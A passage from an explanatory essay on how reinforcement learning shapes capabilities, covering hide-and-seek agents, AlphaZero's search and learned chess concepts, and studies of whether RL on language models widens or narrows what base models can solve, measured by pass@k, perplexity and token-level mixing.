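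The sceptic is right about separate moves but not about long strategies. A strategy connects moves to situations. Hiders playing at random locked boxes in the middle of the floor as readily as boxes in doorways, and training changed this. With a limit of 25 million episodes, selection counts as the origin of shelters that need long carries, even though every push and grab involved was common before training.

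Reward could contribute to the origin of shelter-building through cumulative selection, because agents could earn it before they had built a complete shelter. A box that covers half a doorway hides someone some of the time, and an agent that has learned to put one there is closer to blocking the doorway completely.

The contest also gave agents some reward to learn from at the start, because random hiders are sometimes out of sight and random seekers sometimes see them. If the teams improve at a similar pace, neither wins all the time for long. The agents' actions varied because they chose them with some randomness, while opponents and random layouts put them in new situations and changed which actions earned reward.

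### How AlphaZero used search

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained AlphaZero separately on chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They gave it the rules of each game, and it started with random parameters and trained by playing against itself. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

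AlphaZero's network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, together with an estimate *v* of the final result. Before each move, the program also runs a *tree search*, in which it explores possible continuations. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions, or that it has seldom tried. The share of the search that each move receives gives a second, usually better, set of probabilities, π. Training reduces the following loss, where *z* is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss) and **p** is the network's own set of probabilities:

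$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first part trains the network to predict results, and the last keeps the parameters θ small. The middle part is the loss used in imitation, with the search supplying the demonstrations. Suppose a move gives immediate checkmate and the network assigns it a probability of 1 in 30. Once the search tries the move, it finds the win, and most of the remaining search goes to that move. The network then learns the move as fast as it would by imitation, without the extra delay that rare responses have under the policy gradient. It also learns to assign a higher value to positions from which the mate is possible, so later searches can aim for those positions, and the improvement spreads to earlier stages of the game.

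The demonstrations came from the network's own guesses and the rules of chess, so no outside player had to know the move, but the search still had to try it. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes how a later training run encouraged this. The program explored 800 continuations before each move and added random noise to the network's probabilities. For the first 30 turns of a game, counting both players, it also chose moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had explored them.

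Variation in AlphaZero therefore came from noise, from an opponent that improved at the same rate, and from the search. The search also did some of the selecting, because it compared moves before the program played one. AlphaZero combined reward with search, so its success is weaker evidence about what reward alone can do than the hide-and-seek result is.

### When chess concepts became detectable

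McGrath and colleagues followed the network over a million training steps. They took positions from human games and scored each one on chess concepts such as king safety. They trained a *probe*, a simple formula, to predict these scores from the activity in one layer of the network. Because the positions stayed the same, any improvement in prediction between two stages of training had to come from changes in the network.

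Many concepts became easier to predict from about 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training. Stockfish's score for a position was almost impossible to predict at first. Predictions began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, probes in the middle of the network accounted for more than 75% of the variation in the score. A second training run gave similar results.

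A probe can't show that the network uses a concept, and it may detect something merely correlated with the concept. Some concepts could also be predicted before any training, such as the number of pieces each side has, which can be read directly from the input. McGrath and colleagues therefore examined which concepts best explained the network's estimate of who was winning. *Material*, the value of the pieces on the board, began to help explain the estimate at 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and the mobility of the pieces did so from 32,000.

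Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's contributors, compared games between versions from different stages of training before he saw these measurements. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of material and often lost pieces in bad exchanges, while the version at 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of it. His judgement of how the program played agrees with the measurements.

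Standard openings became common between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, after the network had begun to value material. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a good opening brings a clear advantage only once a player knows roughly what the pieces are worth. This would be another case in which learning one thing changes what reward favours next.

For single opening moves, training mostly spread moves the network already played. At first, it gave each of the 20 possible first moves a probability of about 5%. After White's most popular first move, a king's pawn advance, four standard replies initially had a combined probability of 20%, the same as if all 20 legal replies were equally likely. This later grew to 80%.

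Random play is much less likely to produce longer sequences of moves. McGrath and colleagues assume about 25 possible moves per turn. Random players would then reach the Ruy Lopez, an opening that takes five turns, about once in 10 million games, and any particular six-turn continuation of it about once in 2 million billion games. A million training steps used roughly 140 million games, so random play would have produced the opening about 14 times, but almost certainly not the longer sequence.

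A strategy allows more than one sequence of moves. But even if three of the 25 moves were good enough every time, a random player would choose 40 good moves in a row in only about one in 10^37 games. It can earn its first rewards without doing so, because its opponent is just as bad.

Chance still influenced which openings the network favoured. Black has two main replies to the Ruy Lopez, and McGrath and colleagues consider them about equally good. Four training runs with different random seeds gave one of them, the Berlin defence, probabilities of 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%. The two runs that gave it a low probability favoured the other reply. Reward explains why every run came to favour a sound reply, but not why a particular run came to favour the Berlin.

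### Concepts that human games lacked

AlphaZero trained without human games, but it may still have only rediscovered what people knew. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked in AlphaZero for concepts that human players had not developed. They took positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and compared the line that the search preferred with inferior ones. They defined a concept as a direction in the network's activity that consistently distinguished the preferred line from the inferior ones.

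The researchers tested each concept on an earlier version of the network that seldom chose the same moves as the later one. They kept the concept only if it helped the earlier version find those moves in new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not describe them consistently better than patterns from human games did.

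Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and took a final test with new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Three of the players had 12 puzzles per test and the fourth had 16, so together they solved 13 of 52 before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. The study was small and had no comparison group that practised without those solutions, so some of the gain may come from practice or from easier puzzles. One player did worse on a concept after studying it, finding AlphaZero's move in a puzzle beforehand and missing it in the final test.

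The grandmasters called some of the ideas new or unnatural, but many of the ideas combined familiar ones in unusual ways. In one example, a bishop move provokes a weakness in the opponent's pawns, which later makes a queen sacrifice possible. Human players already use bishop moves to provoke such weaknesses. Schut and colleagues thought the potentially new element was the planned queen sacrifice, after which White continues developing its pieces.

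This strengthens the case that training can produce knowledge its designers lacked. It adds less to the question of origin, because a network with random parameters lacks ordinary chess concepts too. AlphaZero had to learn to value a rook more than a knight, just as it had to learn the ideas that surprised grandmasters.

### Self-play in 2025 and 2026

Later work suggests that the network itself can learn to do some of what search does. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's network could detect a threat of checkmate, which requires looking at least one move ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and found that its network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. However, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned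 preferences for certain moves can override this look-ahead.

Policy-gradient training can also produce strong play without a search to imitate. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. It learned by playing itself, without human games, and its only reward came at the end of each game, for winning or losing. After seven days on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. This supports the hide-and-seek result in a game with a much sparser reward.

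*AgentGarten* (2026) returns to hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, which see the world through images generated by a neural network. The agents again built shelters and used ramps, but they learned by a different method, and the paper warns against comparing its numbers directly with those from 2019. That such different learners developed similar strategies suggests that the game's boxes, ramps and rules strongly influence which strategies develop.

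*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) extends the idea to language models. One network writes computer programs, and another learns to predict their output. The first is rewarded when the second makes progress. This favours programs that are neither too easy nor too hard, much as an improving opponent keeps a game challenging. Both networks start from random parameters. If the second then predicts natural data better, the improvement must come from the programs and the machine that runs them, because neither network was trained on human text.

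## Repeated sampling from base models in mathematics

Unlike AlphaZero and the hide-and-seek agents, a language model begins reinforcement learning after pretraining on text that includes many worked maths problems. If it then becomes good at competition maths, reinforcement learning may only have made it more likely to give solutions it could already produce. One test is to sample the base model hundreds of times on the same problems.

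In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yang Yue and colleagues did this with models that other groups had released. Most came from SimpleRLZoo, which used GRPO and rewarded only correct final answers. Their base models were Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The training problems came from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME24, the 30 questions from a hard 2024 American competition.

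Both models in each pair got the same sampling settings and the same prompt, without the worked examples often used to help base models. The comparison used pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts, with *k* up to 128 on the larger tests and 1,024 on the smaller ones. The difference between solving a problem once in 200 attempts and never solving it matters here, and an average score barely shows it. Pass@k doesn't measure usefulness, since someone without the answer key couldn't pick the one right solution out of 1,024.

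### Where the base models catch up

With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better in every test. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. Two other trained models, chosen for their strong results on AIME24, started nearly 30% ahead but also ended up behind. The pattern was similar for code and for maths problems with pictures, although the starting models in those tests had already had some fine-tuning.

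The curves can cross only if training lowers the model's success rate on some problems, because a model that improved on every problem would lead at every *k*. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

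Yue and colleagues also trained their own models on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested them on 821 others. The table tracks one GRPO run.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems | Pass@256, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
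| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss of coverage. The next 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems but only three on new ones, and coverage of the new problems fell by more than four points. The loss therefore seems to come partly from training for too long on too few problems. When six reinforcement learning algorithms were compared, all were still ahead of the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Three were also very slightly ahead on the new Omni-MATH problems. These differences are small (one point on MATH500 is five problems), but they don't fit the paper's statement that base models consistently do better at large *k*.

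### Lucky guesses

Some of the base models' successes may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but a base model whose answers vary more than its trained version's may well find more correct answers by luck.

To check for this, Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, they first removed questions that the base model could occasionally answer without any working. The base model then had valid solutions to five of the six hard problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. The programming results also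 support this, because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

The numbers are small, and deciding which solutions are valid is hard. For example, the paper presents as correct a base model's solution to a problem about how many people in a town of 900 own all four of certain items. The model first gets a negative number of people, then an impossible equation, and starts again each time. On the third try, it adds up the items as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, giving the right answer, 73. A strict marker would reject the solution for its arithmetic, although the method is sound.

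Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), count an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right, and they find that training widens coverage by this stricter measure. This can happen even though the reward ignores the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, rewarding right answers will on average make sound reasoning more common.

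The stricter count removes the error from lucky guesses but adds error from judging the reasoning. People can't read hundreds of thousands of solutions, so a program has to judge them. If it wrongly accepts one flawed solution in 1,000, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 1,024 flawed solutions, so a problem can still count as solved without valid reasoning, as it could with lucky guesses. The stricter count also still depends on how many attempts are allowed. Wen and colleagues' result therefore weakens the claim that base models have wider coverage, but it doesn't show that base models couldn't produce the valid reasoning.

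### How probable the trained model's solutions already were

Instead of waiting for the base model to produce a solution, one can take a solution from the trained model and calculate how likely the base model was to write it. The usual measure is *perplexity*. For a response of *T* tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token *t*. If every token had a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2, and lower values mean more probable text.

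Yue and colleagues calculated how probable 16 of the trained model's responses to each of two AIME24 problems were under the base model. These responses were about as probable as the more probable of the base model's own responses. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning already lay within what the base model tends to write.

Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is an average that can hide a decisive step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one idea, introduced by a single token that the base model would choose once in a million times. That token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only 1.4%, for example from 1.20 to 1.217. The solution's perplexity would look ordinary, although the base model would almost never find the solution. The analysis does rule out that training taught the model a wholly different way of writing mathematics. Finding out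 whether training changed single choices within a solution would require a token-by-token comparison.

### Prolonged training

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They report that, after much longer reinforcement learning than usual, the trained model solved some tasks on which the base model never succeeded. They also argue that coverage stagnates mainly in fields such as mathematics, where the base model is already well trained. Four of them, including Liu, later joined Wu and colleagues in a study that tested the ProRL models with far more attempts and largely contradicted the earlier conclusion.

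Wu and colleagues tested the base model and the ProRL model on puzzles that *ProRL* had identified as hard for the base model. On nine types of puzzle, both models eventually solved everything. On three other types, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. On three more, the base model overtook it. One of these involves counting the legs of a group of animals. With one attempt, the ProRL model scored 28% and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts, the ProRL model scored only 30% and the base model 40%.

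A single coverage figure can hide a lot of change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the models' results question by question, across maths, science, coding, logic and factual questions. Both models in a pair had the same number of attempts, which ranged from 256 to 16,384 depending on the test. OLMo's figures cover maths only.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
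|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Chance produces some of these gains and losses. If both models have a 1 in 1,000 success rate on a question, each has about a 63% chance of solving it in 1,000 attempts, so nearly half the time only one of them will. But chance adds equally to gains and losses, so it can't explain why ProRL lost 175 questions and gained 48, though it could easily explain the smaller imbalances for Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and OLMo-2. Some of ProRL's 48 gains may also be luck.

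The ratio of losses to gains still exaggerates how tightly the base model limits the trained model, because ProRL's base model had solved 2,563 questions and failed only 841. After training, the model failed 6.8% of the questions the base model had solved and solved 5.7% of those it had failed, so the two rates are close. Comparing rates also changes the argument about mathematics. Only nine of the 48 gains were in maths, but the base model had failed only 136 maths questions. The trained model therefore solved 6.6% of the failed questions in maths, compared with 5.5% of those outside maths.

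Some of the gains also seem to reflect a real change in the model. Wu and colleagues took solutions written by a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured their perplexity before and after training. Perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38 for questions that ProRL had gained on an olympiad test, and rose from 1.70 to 2.12 for questions that it had lost on AIME24. Correct solutions therefore became more probable in the first case and less probable in the second, regardless of whether any particular attempt succeeded.

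Gains can also disappear. In a 300-step run on the 1.5-billion-parameter base model, coverage of AIME25, the 2025 competition, rose from 70% to 73% and then fell to 67%. On the olympiad test, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300 it had gained five and lost 61. Someone who tested only the final model would not learn that it had earlier solved at least eight more questions that the base model had not.

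### Distillation

Yue and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the base model, one trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means it was trained on solutions from that much stronger reasoning model. The distilled version scored well above the base model at every number of attempts. They conclude that distillation, unlike RLVR, can bring in new ways of reasoning.

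The two trained versions had learned from different material, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. Wu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because it used the same base model and the same set of problems for both methods. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions increased coverage on four of six tests and left it unchanged on the other two. Reinforcement learning increased it on two and reduced it on four. On the olympiad test, fine-tuning gained 49 questions and lost 25, while reinforcement learning gained 25 and lost 61.

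Much of the difference probably arises because reward can reinforce a rare solution only after the model produces it, whereas distillation trains the model on solutions the teacher has already produced. Distillation can therefore be the origin of a solution for the student, but the teacher's training must then explain where the solution came from.

ProRL also complicates the word "base" because it started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Some of what its "base model" could do within 8,192 attempts had therefore come from a larger model that was itself trained by reinforcement learning. Saying that reinforcement learning merely draws out abilities already in the base model doesn't explain how the base model acquired them.

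### How a rising reward can hide a loss

Rewarding correct answers can make some correct answers disappear, which Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call *coverage collapse*. Limited sampling is one possible cause, since a good response that doesn't turn up in a batch gets no reward. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, they prove that the collapse can also happen when training follows the exact average update, which removes chance in sampling.

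Their example has one prompt. The base model gives the best response, with a reward of 1, with probability 1/6. It gives a slightly worse one with probability 1/3, and otherwise one of many worthless responses. For illustration, suppose the slightly worse response earns 0.97 and there are 100 worthless ones. The average reward is then 0.49.

The plain policy gradient changes each response's score in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. For the best response, this is 1/6 × 0.51, or 0.085. For the slightly worse one, it is 1/3 × 0.48, or 0.16. The worse response's score rises almost twice as fast because the model gives that response twice as often. This is the extra factor of *p* from the update calculation. The table shows approximately what happens next if training is smooth.

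| Best response | Slightly worse response | Worthless responses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 0.49 |
| 15% | 57% | 28% | 0.70 |
| 6% | 85% | 9% | 0.89 |
| 0.8% | 98.2% | 1.0% | 0.96 |
| 0.01% | 99.98% | 0.01% | 0.97 |

The reward rises with each row of the table, while the best response becomes more than 1,000 times rarer. In the last row, it is still the only response with a reward noticeably above average, but it is so rare that the update barely changes its probability. It will eventually become common again, but if the worse response earns 0.997, the proof implies that getting and staying within 0.001 of the best possible reward takes more than 10^25 updates at a learning rate of 0.2. Drawing responses from the base model and keeping the best one would find the best response in six attempts on average.

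A maths checker scores every answer 0 or 1, so one answer to a problem can't score slightly below another. The same thing can still happen when a model chooses between methods. Suppose one method solves every problem, another solves 97% of them, the rest solve none, and the model chooses among them with the same probabilities whatever the problem. The methods then get average rewards of 1, 0.97 and 0, and training proceeds as in the table. Pass@1 rises from 49% to 97%. But given 256 attempts at one of the 3% of problems that need the better method, the base model would almost certainly solve it, while the trained model has about a 2.5% chance. This is an extreme case, because real models can adapt their method to the problem, but it produces the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues found.

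In practice, too, models' answers become more concentrated. Wu and colleagues measured the *entropy* of the final answers, which is higher when a model spreads its attempts over more answers. For ProRL, entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, which is like going from an even choice among nearly four answers to an even choice between two, while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%.

### Resetting the reference

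Trainers often try to limit such losses with a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a *reference* model, normally the base model. But a strong penalty keeps the model too close to the base model to improve much, and a weak one allows the collapse. Huang and colleagues prove that in their example no setting of the penalty avoids both problems. The penalty also failed to help in an experiment by Yue and colleagues, where adding a small one left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

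What does help in theory is to keep the penalty strong but regularly replace the reference with the latest version of the model. Each round then makes only a modest change. If training solves the round's problem exactly, the new probabilities are

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{reference}}(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}$$

where *r* is the reward of response *y*, and a smaller η means a stronger penalty. The reward multiplies each response's probability by a factor that doesn't depend on how common the response is, as in the replicator equation. In the example above, with η = 1, the best response goes from 17% to 25% after one round, 36% after five, 69% after 50 and 91% after 100. It never becomes rarer than it was in the base model.

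A fixed reference with a penalty 100 times weaker has exactly the same solution as 100 of these rounds, but training reaches it differently. Starting from the base model with a weak penalty, gradient steps first make the common, slightly worse response more likely and then have to reverse that change. With resets, each target is close enough for the steps to reach it without this reversal. In a simulation of a similar example, training with a fixed reference took 7,364 updates to reach a reward of 0.99. Resetting the reference every 100 updates reduced this to 2,911, and resetting it every ten reduced it to 520.

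ProRL and DeepSeek-R1 both used periodic resets. Liu and colleagues used them because the penalty could come to dominate the loss and slow training. Resets may be part of why ProRL could train for so long, but nobody has shown this, because Wu and colleagues compared complete training recipes, not their individual components.

ProRL's 175 lost questions also show that resets, in practice, don't prevent every loss. Huang and colleagues guarantee only that, for most prompts, the model keeps giving an optimal response at least half as often as the base model did. This guarantee holds only if each round gets close enough to its target, and they note that practitioners commonly take just one to four gradient steps per round. Their full results also treat a response as a single unit and assume that the model's features stay fixed, so it is unclear how well they apply to a large network writing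 thousands of tokens.

Preserving coverage also does not expand it. The number of updates in the guarantee grows in proportion to how rare the optimal response is in the base model, so extremely rare responses remain unreachable in practice.

### Predicting what more training will add

For the kind of training in these studies, where a model answers once and a program checks the answer, the base model's pass@k is a useful rough forecast. If the base model solves a problem a few times in 256 attempts, reinforcement learning could plausibly make the solution reliable, but it often won't. After 450 steps, GRPO solved 28% of the new Omni-MATH problems on the first attempt, while the base model could solve 69% of them at least once in 256 attempts.

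If the base model fails a problem thousands of times, the trained model will probably fail it too, although ProRL's trained model solved about one in 18 of the questions its base model had missed. Later versions of a model may have lost solutions that earlier ones had, which is a reason to measure coverage during training and keep the earlier versions.

Yue and colleagues describe their finding as one about current methods, so it should not be read as a general limit on reinforcement learning. They suggest that pretraining makes a language model succeed often enough to be rewarded, but also makes it unlikely to try anything far from what it already writes. They expect better exploration, or training in which a model acts repeatedly and sees the results, to do more. Both would change the variation available for selection, and a base model's pass@k on single answers is weak evidence of what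 either could achieve.

The forecast is also untested at the scale where people would most like to use it. These experiments used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and many of the training runs were short. Repeating the comparison on a leading system would require the model from before reinforcement learning, which its developer usually keeps private.

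## Which choices a trained model makes differently

Neither pass@k nor perplexity shows which choices training changed. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for those choices one token at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model, with GRPO on maths problems, without supervised fine-tuning first. They gave the base and trained models 16 attempts at each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

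Training also changed how the model writes. Its average response grew from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens. It wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response, up from 0.3, and usually began with "Alright, I have this problem". Any of these changes could have caused the gain or merely accompanied it, as colour accompanied size in Sober's toy. To find out, Zhang and colleagues changed how the base model generates text, without training it, and measured how much of the 9.32-point gain each change recovered.

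### Favouring the likeliest responses

If reinforcement learning only concentrates probability on what the base model already finds likely, one should be able to do the same without training. *Power sampling*, which Karan and Du introduced in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draws each whole response *y* with a probability proportional to a power of its original probability:

$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}$$

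Zhang and colleagues set α to 4, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Power sampling differs from sharpening each token separately. Suppose a response can begin with A, which has probability 0.4 and only one continuation, or B, which has probability 0.6 and six equally likely continuations. Raising the first token's probabilities to the fourth power makes the model choose B 84% of the time. Power sampling applies the same power to complete responses, one with probability 0.4 and six with probability 0.1 each, so it chooses A 98% of the time. A 2026 follow-up by Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, explains that the method favours tokens that lead to a few likely continuations over tokens that lead to many less likely ones.

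Nobody can calculate the sum over all possible responses, so the sampler repeatedly rewrites part of a response and uses the probabilities of the old and new versions to decide which to keep. Karan and Du had found that this worked about as well as GRPO, but Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results. On MATH-500, power sampling raised pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained model reached 84.4%. On AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, the score was 10.0% with or without it. On AIME 2025 it rose from 9.6% to 13.8%, but *greedy decoding*, which always takes the likeliest token, gave 13.3%.

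The sampler may be part of the cause. On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition nearly doubled. Repetitive text is often very probable, so a method that favours probable text may favour repetition. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler that targets the same distribution, runs 7 to 40 times faster, and did at least as well as the original in 13 of 16 comparisons, but those comparisons didn't include AIME.

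Even a perfect power sampler would test only one kind of sharpening. A round of training with a KL penalty multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\eta r(y)}$, so setting the reward to $\log p(y)$ and η to 3 gives exactly $p(y)^4$. Power sampling is therefore what reinforcement learning would produce if it rewarded responses for being likely instead of correct. Likely responses are mostly correct on easy problems, but on AIME the base model is wrong nine times out of ten, so making its most likely answers more common often makes wrong answers more common. The result counts against the idea that training amplifies whatever is already likely under the base model, but training may still amplify correct responses that the base model rarely gives.

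### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues next had the two models write each response together. At each step, both models rank the possible next tokens given the text so far. If they rank the same token first, the base model samples a token from its own probabilities as usual. If they rank different tokens first, the trained model supplies its top token. Their top tokens differ at about 4% of positions.

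Two other conditions help explain the result. In the first, the base model must begin with "Alright" and gets no further help. In the second, it begins with "Alright" and then takes its own top choice wherever the two models disagree.

| Condition | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% | 0% |
| Begins with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% | 35% |
| Also takes its own top choice at disagreements | 14.74% | 36.67% | 51% |
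| Takes the trained model's top choice at disagreements | 18.44% | 43.33% | 91% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% | 100% |

The mixed method recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, it recovered between 87% and 107% for three pairs of models, including one pair from the Llama family.

The mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, almost as many as the trained model's, so 4% amounts to about 250 tokens per response. The base model continues from each of these tokens, so a borrowed word near the beginning can change the whole solution, including the parts that the base model writes.

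The 35% figure for the opening word is less certain because it represents 3.2 percentage points, and the base model's score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. Forcing "Alright, I" instead of "Alright" gave only 11.6%. The opening could still plausibly have some effect. When no opening is forced, the base model usually starts with "To" or with "Assistant", a label from the chat format. "Alright" may lead it to continue like the texts in its pretraining data that work through a problem at length.

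The third row of the table supports the sharpening view more than Zhang and colleagues suggest. About half the gain came from one opening word and the base model's top choices, with the trained model only marking where to use them. Most of the remaining gain required tokens that were not the base model's top choice, so the base model gave each of them a probability of at most one half.

### Better choices without the loss of variety

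The mixed method also kept more of the base model's variety. In a separate run with more attempts, it still led the base model at 256 attempts, whereas the trained model had lost its lead by then, as in the pass@k comparisons of other models.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Mixed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

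At 256 attempts, the mixed method leads the trained model by 6.1 points, or about seven problems (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model is nearly as large but may be due to chance, since the interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7. A version with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with 72.5% for the mixed method, 66.8% for the trained model and 68.3% for the base model.

The mixed method's advantage comes from combining the two models within each response. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having the trained model write 92% of the responses and the base model write the other 8%. This mixture of whole responses had the same pass@1 as the mixed method, but solved only 61.45% of the problems at 256 attempts.

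Reinforcement learning seems to have improved some choices and made the responses less varied, and these effects can be partly separated. Testing only the trained model can hide the value of the improved choices, because the loss of variety reduces its coverage. But the result doesn't show that training created solutions the base model couldn't reach. The mixed method is a combination that nobody trained, it has to run both models for every token, and 256 attempts is still a limited number.

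### Why inserting "Wait" by rule fails

The trained model often writes "Wait", but inserting the word into the base model's output made its answers less accurate. Zhang and colleagues wrote a rule that inserts "Wait" whenever the base model starts a new section heading just after a formula, and pass@1 fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Pass@1 was 4.3% with a similar rule for "Re", the start of words such as "Re-examining", and 2.3% with both rules together.

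Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model does well with nearly six uses of "Wait" per response. Some of those responses may have been going badly already, since the rule tends to keep inserting the word once it has started. But even on problems that the base model can sometimes solve, only 2% of responses with one insertion were right, compared with 27% of those with none.

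In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* "Wait", because it became common. A useful check at the right moment more likely earned the reward. A rule that inserts the word without regard to the argument interrupts sound reasoning as readily as it catches mistakes. However, Zhang and colleagues ruled out only the simple rules they tried, and a rule that responded to the content of the solution might do better.

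"Wait" is also a small part of what the trained model contributes. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful mixed responses to problems on which the base model had failed 16 times. Opening and pause words, together with "Re", made up 2.6% of the borrowed tokens that changed the text. About 75% were other content words, many of which only changed the wording, such as "maybe" for "perhaps".

### Learning when to reason

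Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that base models can already carry out reasoning steps and that training mainly teaches them when to use each one. The researchers sort the sentences in a solution by role, such as stating the next step or giving background facts.

One AIME problem that fits this account well is to count the pairs of integers (*x*, *y*) between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The expression factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, which gives two families of solutions, one with 67 pairs and the other with 51. These add up to 118, but (0, 0) belongs to both families, so the answer is 117. The base model could find the families, but in 16 attempts it never answered 117 and twice answered 118. In one mixed response, when the text had reached 118, the base model's top choice was to start a new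 heading, while the trained model's was "Wait". After "Wait", the base model wrote most of the check, found the overlap and subtracted one.

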